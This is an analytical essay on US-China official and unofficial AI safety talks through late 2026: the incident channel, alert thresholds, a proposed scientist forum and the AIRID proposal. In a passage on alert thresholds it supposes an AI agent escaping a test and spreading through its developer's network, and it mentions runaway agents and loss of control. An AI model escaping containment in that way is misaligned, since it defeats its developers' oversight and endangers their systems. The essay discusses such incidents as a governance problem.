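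In August 2024 Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time that the Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks. That round never took place. In November Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official talks modest. Asia Society, writing before the talks resumed in 2026, counted the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI.

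The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump replaced Biden, without a Taiwan crisis or spy scandal to end it. The State Department post that Center had held lapsed too. Asia Society blames the channel's end mainly on how it was staffed.

### From Beijing to the White House

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between the two governments. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented it as two leading AI powers working together, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026).

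Trade officials ended up running the official dialogue. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China National Radio (2026). China's commerce ministry announced the conversation alongside tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

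Observers had not expected much. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, had told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Neither government appears to have published a definition since.

Xi then met Trump at the White House on September 24. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should continue their AI dialogue, jointly prevent misuse, and "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". An American official could fairly read that last phrase as a complaint about export controls.

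The presidents finished their talks without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). But the statements that followed announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

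A Chinese source close to the negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The source was speaking to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account connected to China's state broadcaster, for its piece *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss").

The same post sets out three subjects for November. The first is how to grade risks, including which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. The second is which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. The third is how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard. The list is unofficial, but it is probably a good guide to what Beijing wanted.

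Bessent gave a slightly different list on November 10, when he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

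### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. This may have been the promised exchange, but the two governments had described that exchange differently. The White House fact sheet from September said only that the next exchange would "occur by November 2026", and IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took that to mean the presidents' meeting. On that reading, the exchange took place. The Chinese statement promised a dialogue specifically about AI, which sounds more like a separate session for officials. Neither government seems to have announced such a session by early December.

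On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"; Abiri, 2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November, though officials may have met quietly.

There is also little agreement about what the presidents decided. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

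Bessent claimed more the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and called this a major achievement of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version but not the second. If Bessent is right that there was an agreement, it goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons but was clear about its scope.

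BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Bessent's quoted remarks, so the phrase is weak evidence that the presidents agreed on anything more. The article also says Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

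The presidents evidently talked about AI and may have agreed on a military principle, but there is no public sign that they settled how to grade risks, how to test models before release, or when to send an alert. Their next chance to do so is at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the talks still lack

The most basic gap in the official talks is the lack of a settled lead agency. Security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva meeting, and the Treasury now leads for the United States. It helps that Bessent and He can speak to their presidents directly and already meet often. But the Treasury does not test AI models, and a dialogue that depends on one secretary's interest could lapse when he leaves, as the Geneva talks did.

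EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. An official who receives a warning at night about a runaway AI agent needs someone on hand who can judge whether the warning is plausible.

The two sides use different names for the subject. Washington's term is "super intelligence", which many researchers reserve for systems far more capable than people, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a channel for "SI incidents" covers today's models.

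The threshold for an alert is the hardest of these problems, because lowering it adds unimportant alerts and raising it misses important incidents. Suppose a government hears of 500 AI incidents a year, and the other country would badly want to know about five of them. A low threshold might catch all five, along with a tenth of the other 495. The other country would then get about 55 alerts a year, roughly one a week, and only 9% of them would matter. A high threshold might catch three of the five and 1% of the rest. The other country would then get about eight alerts a year, and 38% of them would matter, but the two missed incidents could be the worst of the five.

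A government might also prefer the high threshold because rivals learn something from each alert about what the country's models can do and how well its labs control them. Governments will have to decide how much embarrassment they can accept, but they would decide better with an estimate of how many alerts each threshold would produce.

### Which gaps scientists could fill

A forum could make that estimate from published cases. Its secretariat would write up 20 past incidents without naming countries or companies, and ask each member privately which ones deserved an alert. If the American and Chinese members each chose half the cases, they would agree on about ten by chance. Agreement on 11 would mean little, but agreement on 17 would suggest that they had a similar idea of what is serious.

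The cases on which the forum's members disagreed would be the most useful to discuss. For example, an AI agent might escape from a test and spread through its developer's own network, but no further. An American member might want an alert because the same thing could happen in China, while a Chinese member might consider it the company's internal business. Negotiators should know about that difference before an incident, and the forum would need about an afternoon to identify it.

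Scientists could also work on how to tell an accident from an attack. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua scholar who warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. She thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is unrealistic and proposes four narrower activities: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises with imaginary incidents, discussion of terms, and communication about real incidents. Scientists could start on the first three without waiting for either government.

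For such an exercise, scientists could list the records that would help show that an incident was accidental, such as the developer's instructions to the AI agent and a log of what the agent did. Officials would then know what to ask for, although a government that had ordered an attack could forge the records.

| Gap | What a scientist forum could do | What only governments can do |
|---|---|---|
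| Shared terms | Compare definitions and draft new ones in both languages | Adopt them |
| Alert thresholds | Try them out on past incidents | Decide how much to reveal to a rival |
| Technical staff | Suggest experts and help train them | Appoint people and give them access to secrets |
| Lead agency | Very little | Choose one and keep it when leaders change |
| News of incidents | Design a common reporting form | Require companies to report |
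| Tests before release | Compare published methods | Delay a model that fails |
| Export controls | Describe their effects on research | Change them |

The most easily overlooked gap is in how governments learn about AI incidents. A company will usually know before its government does that one of its models has misbehaved, and a government can't warn the other side about an incident it hasn't heard of. The official US-China channel will therefore be limited by each country's own reporting rules, which scientists can advise on but not enforce.

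The forum also needs someone to give its drafts to. If nobody knows who will run the incident channel, a well-tested set of thresholds could sit unused for years. Until the governments name someone, the best the forum can do is publish its work where that person will later find it.

### When governments stop talking

When Beijing cut off military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it also suspended cooperation on illegal drugs, crime and climate change, even though climate change threatens both countries and has nothing to do with Taiwan. The climate talks resumed within months, well before the military ones. Talks on AI safety might be just as vulnerable to suspension.

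A hotline can also fail when people need it. During the 2023 balloon incident, Beijing chose not to use an existing telephone link. Either government could easily make the same choice about the AI channel, especially if an AI incident had already angered it.

Unofficial talks on AI have been more regular than official ones. The two governments went about 28 months without a formal conversation on AI, from May 2024 to September 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. In that time IDAIS met three times, and the Brookings-Tsinghua group kept meeting. During the freeze in military talks that began in 2022, the White House used unofficial dialogues to float ideas for ending it.

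The longer record is more mixed. The academies' talks apparently lapsed after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and the Beijing and Hawaii dialogue ended when the Pentagon withdrew its money. Unofficial talks often fail for different reasons than official ones, including lost funding, refused visas and spy scandals. This makes them useful as a second channel, since one may stay open when the other closes. In a severe crisis, though, Beijing could cancel official meetings and refuse scientists exit permits on the same day.

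An unofficial channel cannot fully replace an official one, even if it stays open. In 2023 an American academic could have asked Chinese colleagues how Beijing viewed the balloon incident, but none of them could have spoken for the Chinese military.

### The proposed risk and incident dialogue

Just before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren published a proposal for an official dialogue to address some of these problems. Their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID) borrows from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, limited to a narrow subject and useful to both.

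AIRID would have four functions:

1. Developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's rules.
3. Setting up procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. Consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, which the governments would introduce in phases. Appointed representatives would lead the dialogue, much as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the high-level talks the two countries held under President Obama. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing military channels, including the maritime talks and the defense telephone link, would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

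The maritime talks were among the meetings Beijing canceled in 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. This precedent is fairly good evidence that a narrow official dialogue can resume after a crisis, but not that it will continue during one, when an incident channel matters most.

AIRID would still be better than a scientist forum at most of this work. It could use secret information, and its industry participants would know about incidents that academics had never heard of. Its third and fourth functions also require governments, because academics cannot send an official alert or make a company explain what went wrong.

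The two proposals overlap mainly on definitions. Academics could start drafting those now, while the governments decide whether to set up anything like AIRID, and hand over the drafts if a subgroup ever meets. The forum would also let people say when they think their own government is wrong, which officials would find very awkward. A Chinese scientist might tell an American, at least privately, that Beijing is underestimating loss of control, but a Chinese official could hardly do so.

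### What critics fear

Some Americans worry that talking to China about safety will lead to limits on American companies, and the dialogue's supporters have given them some reason to. Abiri argues in his Caixin article that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He adds that an idea now built into American policy stands in the way. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might be slow at the federal level but that California could try things first. Critics who already think California regulates too much would take this as close to an admission that cooperation will bring more regulation.

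Neither dialogue can bind an American company. Only the US government could do that, and Trump has said clearly that he does not want to. Bessent put pre-release testing on the agenda, while insisting that American labs must keep their lead. But a forum could well increase the pressure for regulation. Many natural candidates for membership have signed IDAIS statements calling for mandatory testing, and critics would notice. The forum could reduce this problem by publishing its members' findings and leaving recommendations about regulation to other groups.

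Others expect Beijing to use any conversation about AI safety to attack export controls. It did so in Geneva, and Brookings lists chip controls among the issues the new dialogue must deal with. Putting AI into the trade talks makes this more likely, because the same officials are already bargaining over tariffs and technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute remained unresolved after the presidents met.

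This is a better argument for a scientist forum than against one. Chinese members would probably raise export controls, which affect their own research, but their American colleagues could not offer them any chips. Once everyone had said what they thought, there would be little point in discussing the controls further. Negotiators, by contrast, can hold up safety talks for months in the hope of winning a concession.

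The strongest objection to the forum is that official talks make it redundant. For years its supporters could argue that scientists should talk because governments would not. Now the governments are talking, and they have classified information, authority and access to the labs. Few people understand both AI and China, and academic meetings take up time they could spend helping officials.

That would be persuasive if the official talks had technical working groups that met several times a year. So far they have consisted of one conversation during a round of trade talks and any discussion between the presidents in Shenzhen. If the governments set up something like AIRID, the forum should probably stop working on alerts and definitions and spend its time on forecasts and on disagreements that officials cannot discuss openly.
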